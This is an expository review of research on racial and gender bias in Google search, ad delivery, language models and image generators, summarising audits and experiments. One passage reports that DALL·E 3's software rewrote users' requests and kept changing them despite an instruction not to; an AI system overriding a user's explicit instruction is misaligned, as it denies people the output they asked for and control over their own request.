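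Google can adapt results to the searcher, so researchers have to work to keep search conditions constant. Some clear the browser's history and cookies before every search. Others use programs that imitate a user under controlled conditions, which *Finding the white male* (2024), an audit of image results for parliaments, calls virtual agents. To search as if from another country, researchers route the connection through a server there.

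Later studies also repeat the searches under different conditions. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) ran image searches such as "person" and "intelligent person" on four search engines, from three locations, in two browsers and in two rounds. A pattern that appears under all these conditions is unlikely to come from a single browser or a single round of searches.

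Urman and Makhortykh's *Foreign beauties want to meet you* (2022) is one of the largest audits to follow up Noble's work directly. They combined 242 terms for nationalities, regions, ethnic groups and religions with seven words: "people", "women", "men", "females", "males", "girls" and "boys". This produced 1,694 queries, from "Afghan boys" to "Norwegian men". Two identically configured computers, one connected through Washington and one through Dublin, sent the whole list on nine days between 21 July and 5 August 2020. The researchers shuffled the order each time because one query can affect the results of the next. They also left gaps between collection days because they had found in testing that Google would start blocking them after several days of continuous searching.

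Even a good audit has limits. *Perceptions in Pixels*, which uses real people's queries, points out that earlier audits of image search mostly relied on queries the researchers had chosen by hand, and so covered narrow categories such as occupations. Urman and Makhortykh can report how many of their 1,694 queries brought up dating advertisements, but not how often an ordinary person sees such a page. They also acknowledge that auditing outputs doesn't show where a bias came from, the same limitation Burns found in Noble's screenshots.

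### Arrest advertisements beside Black names

Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University saw an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" when she searched for her own name. Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records, had placed the ad but had no arrest record for her in its database. Searches for "Kristen Lindquist" and "Jill Foley" brought up no ads suggesting an arrest, although the company had arrest records under both names.

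In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a coincidence. She started with first names that earlier researchers had found to be much more common among Black babies, such as DeShawn and Ebony, or among white babies, such as Geoffrey and Emma. The ads appeared only in searches for full names, so she collected 2,184 full names of real people from professional web pages and social media. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88 percent of those with Black-associated first names looked Black, and 96 percent of those with white-associated first names looked white. Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she searched for each name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that showed ads supplied by Google. She cleared her cookies before every search.

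Instant Checkmate's advertisements came in many versions. Some only offered a person's records, while others suggested an arrest.

| Site | Ads for Black-associated names | Share suggesting an arrest | Ads for white-associated names | Share suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | 488 | 60% | 638 | 48% |
| Google.com | 366 | 92% | 66 | 80% |

Sweeney calculated that differences this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times on Reuters and less than once in a hundred on Google. She also compared them with a rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring, though it doesn't legally apply to advertisements. Under that rule, a group may have suffered discrimination if it gets a favourable outcome less than 80 percent as often as another group. If a neutral advertisement counts as the favourable outcome, Black-associated names got one 77 percent as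 often as white-associated names on Reuters and 40 percent as often on Google.

These percentages leave out people whose names triggered no Instant Checkmate advertisement, and including them makes the gap on Google much wider. Google showed 366 of these advertisements for 835 Black-associated names, but only 66 for 1,349 white-associated ones. Some of this gap may have had causes other than race, because results also varied widely among the white-associated names. Google showed none of the advertisements for 80 women named Katelyn and nine for 34 named Jill. The racial pattern also had exceptions on Reuters, where 81 percent of the advertisements for men named Dustin suggested an arrest, compared with 25 percent for women named Imani.

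Sweeney left the cause open. Instant Checkmate might have supplied more arrest wording for Black-associated names, but its founders told her that they gave Google the same text for groups of last names and did not vary it by first name. The other main possibility is that readers' clicks caused the difference. When an advertiser supplies several versions, Google's software at first shows them equally often, then favors those that attract more clicks. If people click "Arrested?" more readily beside DeShawn than beside Geoffrey, the software will show that wording there more often, even if no one at either company thought about race. Sweeney also wondered whether the way Google stored advertisements for fast delivery played a part.

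Sweeney's result is stronger evidence of unequal treatment by race than any of Noble's own searches, because Sweeney fixed the comparison beforehand and ran it thousands of times. But it covers only sponsored results and a single company over one month. The possible harm is also more direct than what Noble described. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees the word "arrested" might reject them, though Sweeney didn't test whether employers do this.

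### The Keyword Planner in 2020

When Urman and Makhortykh searched for "Black girls" in the summer of 2020, they found results quite different from those Noble described. The Markup reported that the query now brought up nonprofits such as Black Girls Code. Its reporters, Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin, also looked at the Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms for advertisers to bid on.

The term "Black girls" brought up 435 suggestions. Google's filter labelled 203 of them, or 47 percent, as "adult ideas", and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and the equivalent terms for boys also brought up mostly pornographic suggestions. "White girls" and "White boys" brought up no suggestions.

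That list would have been of little use to a marketer trying to reach young Black women. Google spokesperson Suzanne Blackburn called the language offensive and said that a filter had failed and that Google would not necessarily have approved advertisements using the suggested terms. Google removed the terms, and soon the tool returned nothing for any combination of a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys".

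In The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020), editor Julia Angwin took the episode as a sign that Google had never fixed the underlying problem after Noble's 2012 article. The reporting shows that the repair to search results hadn't reached the advertising tool eight years later, but it doesn't establish that the two shared a fault. They could have been separate systems that learned the same association from the same searches or web pages.

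Google did not explain the empty result for "White girls". Noble found plenty of pornography that used those words when she searched for them in 2013, so a tool that only collected popular phrases would probably have returned some of it. A likelier explanation, though still a guess, is that somebody had blocked the terms for white children and had not thought to block the others. If so, the racial difference came from an uneven fix, much like Google's removal of one offensive autosuggestion but not another in 2016.

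### Women sorted by nationality

In an audit from the same summer, Urman and Makhortykh examined how Google treated groups that had attracted less publicity, starting with the advertisements. Of the queries that drew at least one advertisement a day on average, 83 percent in the American data and 88 percent in the Irish data used "women", "females" or "girls". More than 90 percent of the advertisements led to dating sites or "mail-order bride" sites, many of them aimed at men looking for a partner from a particular country. "Ukrainian females" drew the most advertisements, about seven per search. Even "Ukrainian males" mainly brought up offers to meet Ukrainian women.

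To check whether advertisers were simply buying the most popular searches, the researchers compared the top queries with random ones that had drawn no advertisements. "Ukrainian females" was usually among the less popular of the group. Advertisers were evidently paying Google for searches about particular nationalities.

To analyze the organic results, the researchers trained a program on the text to calculate how closely words were associated, based on the words that appeared around them. They then checked which nationalities were closely associated with words about sex, dating and appearance. Most of these words, including "sexy" and "gorgeous", were closer to women than to men, although "porn" and "erotic" were closer to men. In the American data, 39 percent of the group terms associated with women had a very high share of sexualized associations, and none of those associated with men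 did. In the Irish data, the figures were 37 percent for terms associated with women and 24 percent for those associated with men.

Urman and Makhortykh conclude that Google sexualized women from the Global South and East more than other women. The advertisements support this well, but the organic results support it less, because the three terms with the most sexualized associations in the Irish data were "Luxembourger", "Dutch" and "Scandinavian". A measure based on word associations also does not reliably distinguish a page that spreads a stereotype from one that attacks it. One result the researchers quote as an example of "colonial fantasies" is an article whose headline repeats a sexual myth about Asian women to debunk it.

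Ethnic and religious terms, including "Black," had few strong sexualized associations, and religious groups attracted no advertisements. By 2020, sexualization in these results followed nationality more than race, which is not the pattern Noble described. The researchers called it "laudable" that Google had cleaned up the results for Black women, and argued that this showed the company could do the same for others. Phillips-Brown's observation about "Thai girls" suggests that Google had still not done so in 2024.

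The language of the query may also affect the results. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* compared the pictures for "Brazilian women" with those for the Portuguese equivalent, "mulheres brasileiras", and linked the sexualized portrayal to a foreign, English-speaking audience. If that is right, Google was reflecting what English speakers wrote and searched for about Brazilian women, and Brazilians had little influence over the results. Noble's argument about outnumbered minorities would then apply to whole countries.

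The audit also included a small test of whether advertising and organic results are connected. In the American data, domains that advertised made up 2.9 percent of the organic links for queries with advertisements and 2.3 percent for queries without them, a difference too large to attribute to chance. In the Irish data the figures were 0.06 and 0.05 percent, a difference that could easily have been chance. Urman and Makhortykh call this preliminary evidence of a connection. It is weak support for Noble's claim that advertising influences organic rankings, since sites that advertise are also likely to optimize their pages for search.

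### Biased compared with what?

Sweeney could compare Black-associated names with white-associated ones. Few people need a comparison to see that pornography is a bad result for "black girls". Pictures of people at work are harder to judge for bias, because a page of nurses or engineers must show some mix of men and women. A researcher has to choose a baseline for the audit, meaning the mix that would count as unbiased.

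The usual baselines are the actual workforce and equal shares. Suppose women hold 20 percent of the jobs in an occupation. The same page of 100 pictures can pass one test and fail the other:

| Women among the 100 pictures | Compared with the workforce | Compared with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Too few | Too few |
| 20 | Accurate | Too few |
| 35 | Too many | Too few |
| 50 | Too many | Equal |

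Neither baseline is more scientific than the other. Someone who wants search to show the world as it is would naturally choose the workforce, while someone worried that girls will rule out a career because they never see women in it may prefer equal shares. Noble's search for "professor style" raised the same choice. Anyone who chooses the workforce must also decide which country's to use, because the American workforce may be a poor standard for a web that people use everywhere.

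*Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) examined pictures of four professions on several online platforms in 2018. It compared them with both labour statistics and the results of a Bing search not restricted to any platform. The Bing comparison helps to separate what one platform does from what the wider web contains.

### Pictures of people at work

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) published the most influential of these studies, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. In late July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations and paid online workers to label the people in them, with three workers for each image. They dropped occupations whose images were hard to classify, such as firefighters in silhouette, and compared the remaining 45 with American labour statistics.

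For an occupation in which half the workers were women, they estimated that about 45 percent of the pictures would show women, with an uncertainty range of 39 to 48 percent. The two baselines are equal for such an occupation, so women were under-represented by either. The gap was much larger for some jobs. According to Langston (2015), women made up 11 percent of the people in pictures of chief executives but 27 percent of American chief executives.

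Kay and colleagues also found signs that the pictures exaggerated stereotypes, so that a mostly male occupation looked even more male. The evidence for this was weaker, because a result like theirs would occur by chance about 6 times in 100, just above the usual cutoff of 5.

Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) was a larger study that used software to classify the faces in over 10,000 pictures for 105 occupations. Men were over-represented in a majority of the jobs, and pictures of women tended to appear lower on the page. Yet the pictures were more mixed than the jobs themselves. HR Dive reported that one gender held at least 80 percent of the positions in 38 percent of the occupations, but dominated only 21 percent of the image searches. This conflicts with the exaggeration Kay and colleagues thought they had found. The two studies looked at different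 occupations five years apart and classified pictures differently, so it is hard to say whether Google had changed or the earlier result was due to chance.

Danaë Metaxa and colleagues came closest to repeating Kay and colleagues' study. In *An Image of Society* (2021), they compared image results with the American workforce of 2020 and estimated that an occupation with 50 percent women would have 42 percent women in its pictures. This is slightly below the 2013 estimate but within its margin of uncertainty, so it gives no sign of improvement and no good evidence of decline. They also counted race, which the earlier study had not. For an occupation in which 22 percent of workers were people of colour, the same share as in the American workforce, 16 percent of the pictures showed people of colour.

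So image search showed over a quarter fewer people of colour than workforce figures would predict, and about a sixth fewer women. These distortions are moderate and consistent across many ordinary queries, which makes them very different from a page of results that is half pornography.

However, a page of image results can show the right number of women and still demean them, a concern close to Noble's. Kay and colleagues noticed that many of the women in pictures of construction workers were sexualized models who had almost certainly never worked on a building site, and they named this the "sexy construction worker problem". When they asked people to rate the pictures, people rated those that went against an occupation's stereotype as less professional and more inappropriate on average, though the raters' own prejudices could explain some of that.

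Race also affects how pictures present people. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI on web* (Makhortykh, 2021) describes an earlier audit that compared results for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" on Google and Bing. Pictures of Black women appeared more often under "ugly". Noble had searched for "beautiful" and "ugly" nearly two years apart, so this paired comparison is better evidence for her point than her own screenshots.

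### Other countries and other subjects

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) looked at the first 100 image results for the word "person", in the local language, in 37 countries. The results showed a larger share of men in countries that scored lower on an international index of gender equality.

The results seem to follow the society around them, which appears to support the mirror defence. But "person" applies equally to everybody, so a search engine that favours men in its results for the word misinforms its users even if it copies the local newspapers exactly. Unequal countries also differ from equal ones in language, wealth and the number of web pages they produce, and a correlation can't separate these influences.

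In other research, a country's level of equality has explained results less well. Urman and Makhortykh chose Ireland and the United States because they had the best and worst scores for gender equality among mainly English-speaking countries. The gap between women and men in sexualized organic results was smaller in Ireland, but the advertisements were slightly more concentrated on women there.

A more recent audit found no connection. For *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) collected 4,381 image results for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims". They searched from 35 locations in the languages used there, using a clean browser and checking that each search appeared to come from the right country. One program estimated the age and gender of the people shown, and another classified the pictures by whether they showed people in the setting of the atrocity,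 such as a camp.

The researchers had expected women and children to outnumber men, because memorials and press photographs have often emphasised them. About 40 percent of the people shown were women, and 14 percent were children. The researchers had also expected most pictures to show life before or after the atrocity, but about 76 percent showed victims in the setting of the atrocity itself. A country's gender equality score was almost unrelated to the share of women in its pictures, and its number of memorial sites was almost unrelated to what the pictures contained. The researchers did find, as expected, that women were somewhat more likely than men to look happy or to be smiling, but the differences were small.

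This suggests that gender bias in one kind of query is a poor guide to bias in another. It doesn't overturn Vlasceanu and Amodio's finding, since a search for historical photographs is a different test from a search for "person". The audit also illustrates the problem of choosing a baseline, because its hypotheses came from the customs of museums and newspapers. Whether 40 percent is too few women depends on whether the pictures should match those customs, the proportion of women among the victims, or an equal split.

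The results varied greatly by location, though the researchers found no clear rule behind the differences. Every picture for the Hebrew query in Israel included people, while in Sweden and Croatia fewer than 60 percent did. A screenshot from any one country would have misrepresented what Google was showing elsewhere.

Some of the imbalance in image search comes from images themselves. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) studied 3,495 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", in more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and in billions of words from the same platforms. They found stronger gender associations in the images than in the text, both for jobs people think of as female and for those they think of as male. PetaPixel's *Google Image Search Results are ‘Amplifying Gender Stereotypes’* (2024) reported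 that the bias was more than four times as strong in images. Women were also more under-represented in images than in text, public opinion or American census data.

Guilbeault told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that a shortage of pictures of women doesn't fully explain the finding. Men appear in more images, he said, but there were ample images of both sexes for every occupation in the study.

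### What the results do to readers

Later researchers most often cite an experiment by Kay and colleagues, who asked people in the United States what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later they showed the same people a page of pictures for an occupation, with the proportion of women altered, and immediately asked again.

People's first estimates of the share of women were fairly accurate. After seeing the pictures, they moved slightly towards the share shown on the page, which accounted for about 7 percent of the new estimate. At that weight, the estimate of someone who saw only women would be about seven percentage points higher than that of someone who saw only men. Few real pages are that extreme. The gap between 50 percent women and the 45 percent that Google typically showed would move an estimate by about a third of a percentage point.

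The effect was small, and the researchers measured it only right after people had looked at the page. They suggested that it might build up over years of seeing similar pages, as some scholars believe happens with television. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. A person who sees hundreds of skewed pages might shift a little each time or stop shifting after the first few.

Search results may influence people's answers more when they know less about the subject. Vlasceanu and Amodio made up search results pages for little-known professions, showed them to participants, and asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. According to the Institute for Public Relations, they ran three studies between December 2021 and February 2022, with 130, 137 and 128 participants. People who saw a more balanced page were more likely to associate the profession with women,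 and chose more women when asked whom to hire. Although the hiring was imaginary, this is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether representational harm leads to allocative harm.

In an experiment described in *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues had a nationally representative sample look up occupations, some people through Google's images and others through written descriptions. Those who used images held more biased beliefs afterwards. The team had registered its plan before the experiment, which makes it harder to look for a favourable result once the data are in.

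Image results can also affect how people feel about their own prospects. Metaxa and colleagues showed people image results for an occupation, varying the proportions of women and people of colour, and asked for their impressions of the occupation and whether they would belong in it. Both proportions affected their answers, as did the viewer's own race and gender. An average across all viewers could therefore hide a larger effect on those who share the race or gender of the people pictured.

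Noble's theory also requires that readers influence the ranking. Kay and colleagues found some evidence for this. People rated pages of results higher when they showed more men for mostly male jobs and more women for mostly female ones. When asked to pick one picture for a business presentation, they tended to choose one of somebody who fitted the stereotype. Neither men nor women had an advantage overall. A search engine that learns from satisfied users would therefore learn to stereotype, even if its engineers and users bore nobody ill will.

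A company also can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem, because earlier research suggests that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender bias in search results, as *Representativeness and face-ism* notes. Sean Munson, one of Kay's co-authors, told the University of Washington (2015) that he would feel better if designers were at least "making conscious choices" about the consequences, but he didn't ask Google to adopt a particular mixture of pictures.

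All these experiments used pictures of people and asked about jobs. The best-known work on the order of results is by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who in 2015 described what they called the "search engine manipulation effect", in which biased rankings alter people's voting preferences. Their work supports Noble's view that the order of results can influence what people think. But the size of this effect can't be used to estimate how much a degrading page about Black girls influences somebody who glances at it, because that person isn't looking for a reason to choose, as a voter comparing two unfamiliar candidates is.

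### What this does to Noble's argument

Noble's claim that Google fixed individual queries but left similar ones unchanged has held up best. In the summer of 2020, the results for "Black girls" were respectable, but the Keyword Planner still connected the same words with pornography, and searches for Ukrainian or Filipino women brought up offers of brides. Sweeney's audit also confirms, for one company's advertisements in 2012, that a system with no stated purpose involving race can treat Black people worse.

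Later studies support only part of the charge that such results are a normal part of how search works. Mild under-representation looks normal, at least for pictures of occupations, where it appeared in 2013 and again in 2020. But Urman and Makhortykh found gross sexualization mainly of women of certain nationalities, and more clearly in the advertisements than in the organic results. The results page of September 2011 was therefore not typical of how Google treated every minority in 2020.

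Noble's claim that search engines "reinforce racism" has the least evidence behind it. The experiments show that results can influence beliefs, but they mostly concern gender and work. Urman and Makhortykh cite research on other media in which sexualized portrayals of women increased sexist attitudes and tolerance of sexual violence, and search probably has some similar effect. To test Noble's case, researchers would have to show some people a page like the one she saved and others a better one, ask both groups what they think about Black girls, and ask again weeks later. They would also have to include Black girls and women, since Metaxa and colleagues found that the same page affects people differently depending on who they are.

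## Do language models carry the same biases?

Image search shows pictures that somebody has already put online. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It generates new text, so it can produce a stereotype in a form that appears on no web page. But it is trained on much of the same web, and its developers make choices similar to Google's choices about ranking.

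### How a pattern in text gets into a model

Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The engineer said that", and the next word is "he" in 700 of them and "she" in 300. In the first stage of training, the model gives each possible next word a probability, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more likely. The usual penalty for each prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. If p is the probability of "he", the average penalty over these sentences is:

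−(0.7 × ln p + 0.3 × ln(1 − p))

The penalty is smallest, about 0.611, when p is 0.7. A model that gave both words an equal chance would have a penalty of 0.693, so training would push it back towards the imbalance in the text.

A real model has to fit patterns from an enormous number of sentences into a fixed set of numbers, rather than keep a table of counts. This lets it handle sentences nobody has written before. This also means it can associate a way of speaking with laziness even if no training sentence says that people who speak that way are lazy.

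The probabilities don't fully determine what the model writes, because its software still has to pick a word:

| How the software picks | "He" in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the probabilities | about 700 |
| After squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, which favours likely words | about 845 |
| Always the likeliest word | 1,000 |

Every row uses the same text and model. The last setting would also turn a 51 percent majority into 100 percent.

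Developers also decide which text to use. Suppose 400 of the "he" sentences and 50 of the "she" sentences come from forums that a developer considers low in quality. Without the forums, 300 "he" sentences and 250 "she" sentences remain, and the share of "he" falls from 70 to about 55 percent. Leaving out a different source could have raised that share.

Later, most developers train the model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. If the raters dislike answers that assume an engineer is a man, the model will call engineers "he" less often, even though the text it first learned from hasn't changed. This training only corrects the biases that raters notice and object to.

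Each of these decisions has a rough counterpart in search:

| Decision | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What to keep | Crawling and indexing pages | Choosing and filtering training text |
| What to learn from it | Words on pages and the links between them | Which words tend to follow which |
| Whose reactions count | Searchers' clicks and raters' judgements | Raters' comparisons of answers |
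| What the user gets | A list of other people's pages | An answer the model has written |

The third row matters most for Noble's point that other searchers outnumber Black girls. Anyone who searches can add to the click records, but a language model's developer chooses and instructs the people who compare the model's answers. The developer can therefore give more weight to a minority's objections, or ignore them.

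### The warning of 2021

The best-known early account of this problem is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. They argued that a huge collection of web text is not necessarily diverse, because some people have better access to the internet, post more and face less harassment when they do. The text therefore over-represents the views of dominant groups, and a model trained on it will tend to repeat them. Introna and Nissenbaum had worried that search engines would hide sites with few links, and Bender and her co-authors were also concerned about people who had written little online.

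Gebru helped lead Google's AI ethics team at the time. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her in 2020 for writing the paper, though the company said it had accepted her resignation. She repeated the argument in the August 2026 interview, describing Wikipedia as "overwhelmingly Western and male".

Later research supports what the paper said about training text. But developers now do much more to a model after it has learned from that text, so knowing which views dominate the web is no longer enough to predict what a model will write. In some tests, models show the opposite bias.

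### Prejudice against a dialect

The most important evidence that training can hide a prejudice without removing it comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted an experiment in which linguists play recordings of two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Instead of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that language models gave to various adjectives as the next word.

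If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the first version and 1 percent after the second, the logarithm of the ratio is ln 2, or about 0.69. Equal probabilities would give zero. Averaging this value over many tweets shows which adjectives the model associates with the dialect, without any mention of race.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that three of the older models associated most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These words were also among the top five that Americans chose for Black people in a 1933 survey. The models' overall associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people. But when the prompts asked about African Americans explicitly, GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives.

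To see whether training on human preferences had caused this split, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had not had such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. They rated the adjectives from −2 for very negative to 2 for very positive:

| Type of association | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| With African Americans, named openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| With African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

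Only the first change was larger than chance would explain. The paper suggests that developers know about open racism and filter it out, but that the usual human preference data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. It compares the result to colour-blind racism. The comparison fits Noble's argument well, since someone who checked GPT-4 by asking what it associated with Black people would have found nothing wrong.

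The prejudice also affected the models' decisions in hypothetical trials. When the researchers described a person accused of an unspecified crime and gave only a tweet as evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of the others. In a murder case, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7 percent of the speakers of African American English and 22.8 percent of the others. No court would decide a case this way, so these figures don't measure harm to real defendants, but they do show that the dialect alone could change a decision. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't explain the result.

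In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same tweets to test three later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models scored the tweets separately, those in standard English got more favorable scores on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. The gaps were larger when the models saw the standard English and dialect versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the average gap grew by about half, measured against how much the gaps varied from tweet to tweet. An employer who uses a model to rank applicants is asking for the same kind of comparison.

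In the side-by-side test, telling two of the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the bias worse. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that models treat Black people well when the prompt mentions race explicitly. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann's team named a racial group and Kondapally's named a dialect. The later study also asked the models to score the tweets' content, and calling a sentence unsophisticated is a little different from calling its author stupid.

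A third test, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), went beyond the United States. Ten models judged people as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, based on 260 statements in four kinds of English. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than standard American English when the models judged tenants, but worse as the relationship became more personal.

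Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality and mostly a race, so race alone can't explain the gap between them. Prestige seems to matter too. But a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, so although two native speakers checked them, the sentences may exaggerate features that models already associate with those varieties.

The three studies show dialect prejudice in model after model since GPT-2. None of them covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, which are far more capable than the models tested.

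### Younger women and older men

Age is a useful test of whether a stereotype is accurate, because there are good records of how old people are. American census data show no systematic difference in age between working women and working men. Yet *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. It found the same pattern in nine language models. In one of them, GPT-2 Large, occupations and social roles associated with men were very likely to be associated with older people too.

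They then had a small ChatGPT model, GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for people in 54 occupations, using male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and how old they sounded. On average, the résumés with women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years later and had nearly a year less experience than those with men's names. This is a fairly direct case of a pattern passing from the web into a model's output, and the mirror defence doesn't apply because the pattern doesn't accurately reflect the workforce.

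When the same model scored the résumés out of 100, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Men gained about 0.04 points more than women per year of age, or roughly one point over 30 years. This difference could still matter if an employer interviews only the top few applicants. But the model was scoring résumés it had written, so older men may have scored well partly because it had given them better work histories. A stricter test would change only the name on an otherwise identical résumé.

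Guilbeault and colleagues also report, however, that young women scored higher than young men. They suggest that a preference for young women and old men could get women hired into junior posts and keep them there, though their experiment did not test promotions. According to Stanford University's summary of the study (2025), the researchers criticized companies for relying too much on simple filters. A filter for offensive words would not flag a résumé that makes a woman a year and a half younger.

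### Invented workers

Companies also use language models to invent typical customers or workers, called personas, when they design products. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for more than 1.5 million personas across 41 American occupations and compared them with official labour statistics.

The models' personas varied far less in gender than real workforces do. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every persona the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99 percent of them the same gender and Gemini 89 percent. This resembles the last row of the table about the engineer, in which a majority in the text becomes a unanimous output. Kay and colleagues found only weak signs that image search exaggerated the gender imbalance of occupations, but the language models clearly exaggerated it.

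The models often gave an occupation the same majority gender as it has in real life, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation they favoured the minority gender. In 20 of those cases they made a mostly male job mostly female. Women are 23 percent of American chefs, for example, yet all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85 percent of its software developers women, although the true figure is 20 percent. Copying the web would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Van der Linden and colleagues think it reflects later training intended to increase diversity.

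The results for race are just as hard to explain by copying. On average, the models underrepresented white workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The 9-point gap is large relative to Black workers' share of the workforce, and they nearly disappeared from many occupations. They remained more visible in a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's output. Gemini came closest to the real mix of races overall but still made 99.9 percent of its housekeepers Hispanic.

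Pay was more equal in the models' output than in real life. In the occupations that allowed a comparison, American men earned a median of $7,592 a year more than women, but three of the models typically gave both the same salary. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the output is used. Equal salaries would mislead a researcher studying the pay gap but might not matter to a novelist.

All the requests used one template, which included an ethnicity for the model to fill in. That may have made the models more likely to describe somebody other than a white American, and the evidence from image generators makes this more plausible.

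### Pictures of "a person"

Image generators make pictures from written descriptions and learn from captioned pictures, many of them taken from the web. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked two generators for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", using each prompt 400 times per generator. Software then estimated the gender and race of the 3,200 faces.

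By this estimate, about 96 percent of the faces were white. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced no Black or Asian faces in 1,600 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 38 Black and 6 Asian faces. The software that assigned the racial labels may have made mistakes, particularly with Google's pictures, whose skin tones varied more than the labels suggest. Even so, the image generators produced almost only white people when the prompt didn't mention race, whereas the text models' personas included too few white people when a form asked for an ethnicity. The systems differ in other ways too, so the wording may not be the only cause.

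The two generators had opposite defaults for gender. Women made up 93.7 percent of Google's pictures, and men made up 70.6 percent of OpenAI's. OpenAI's generator was also very sensitive to wording. It showed a man 99 percent of the time for "a human being" but a woman 72.5 percent of the time for "someone," so its pictures could not have accurately reflected humanity in both cases.

In another audit, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) made more specific requests. They asked three generators for people with particular jobs, surnames and home towns, and compared 45,000 pictures with census figures. All three generally showed too few Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast showed a smaller share of Black people than the census for every request where the census share was above 5 percent. Imagen and Flux Schnell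 over-represented White people, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 under-represented them.

Stable Diffusion's pictures were the furthest from the census but had the widest range of skin tones. Mucher and colleagues do not say whether matching the census or showing a wide range is the right standard. They point out that about 5 percent of American lawyers are Black and ask whether a generator should match that figure or show a more equal future. Audits of image search raised the same baseline problem, but a generator's developer has more freedom to choose an answer, because a search engine can only show pictures that already exist.

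OpenAI made such a choice with an earlier generator, DALL·E 3. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that it drew more women than men in 28 of 30 professions, including 78 percent of chief executives. They discovered that OpenAI's software was rewriting their requests before the generator saw them. "A Doctor" became a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added an instruction not to change the request, the software changed it anyway. (Google's Gemini had caused a scandal in February 2024 with a similar attempt at diversity.)

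Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, got nearly the opposite result from DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024. They used the model through ChatGPT with a list of Finnish occupations, and it drew 272 men and 39 women. Two-thirds of the women were smiling, compared with just over a quarter of the men. Differences in the occupations and in how the researchers accessed the generator could explain much of the disagreement. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust any general statement about how biased a named model is, since a company can change the instructions a model receives without changing the model.

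### When models favour women and Black applicants

Several hiring tests have found language models biased against white and male applicants, whereas models that simply repeated the prejudices of the web should prefer white men for most well-paid jobs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models decide whom to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the best tenth of applicants, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percent. Where a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

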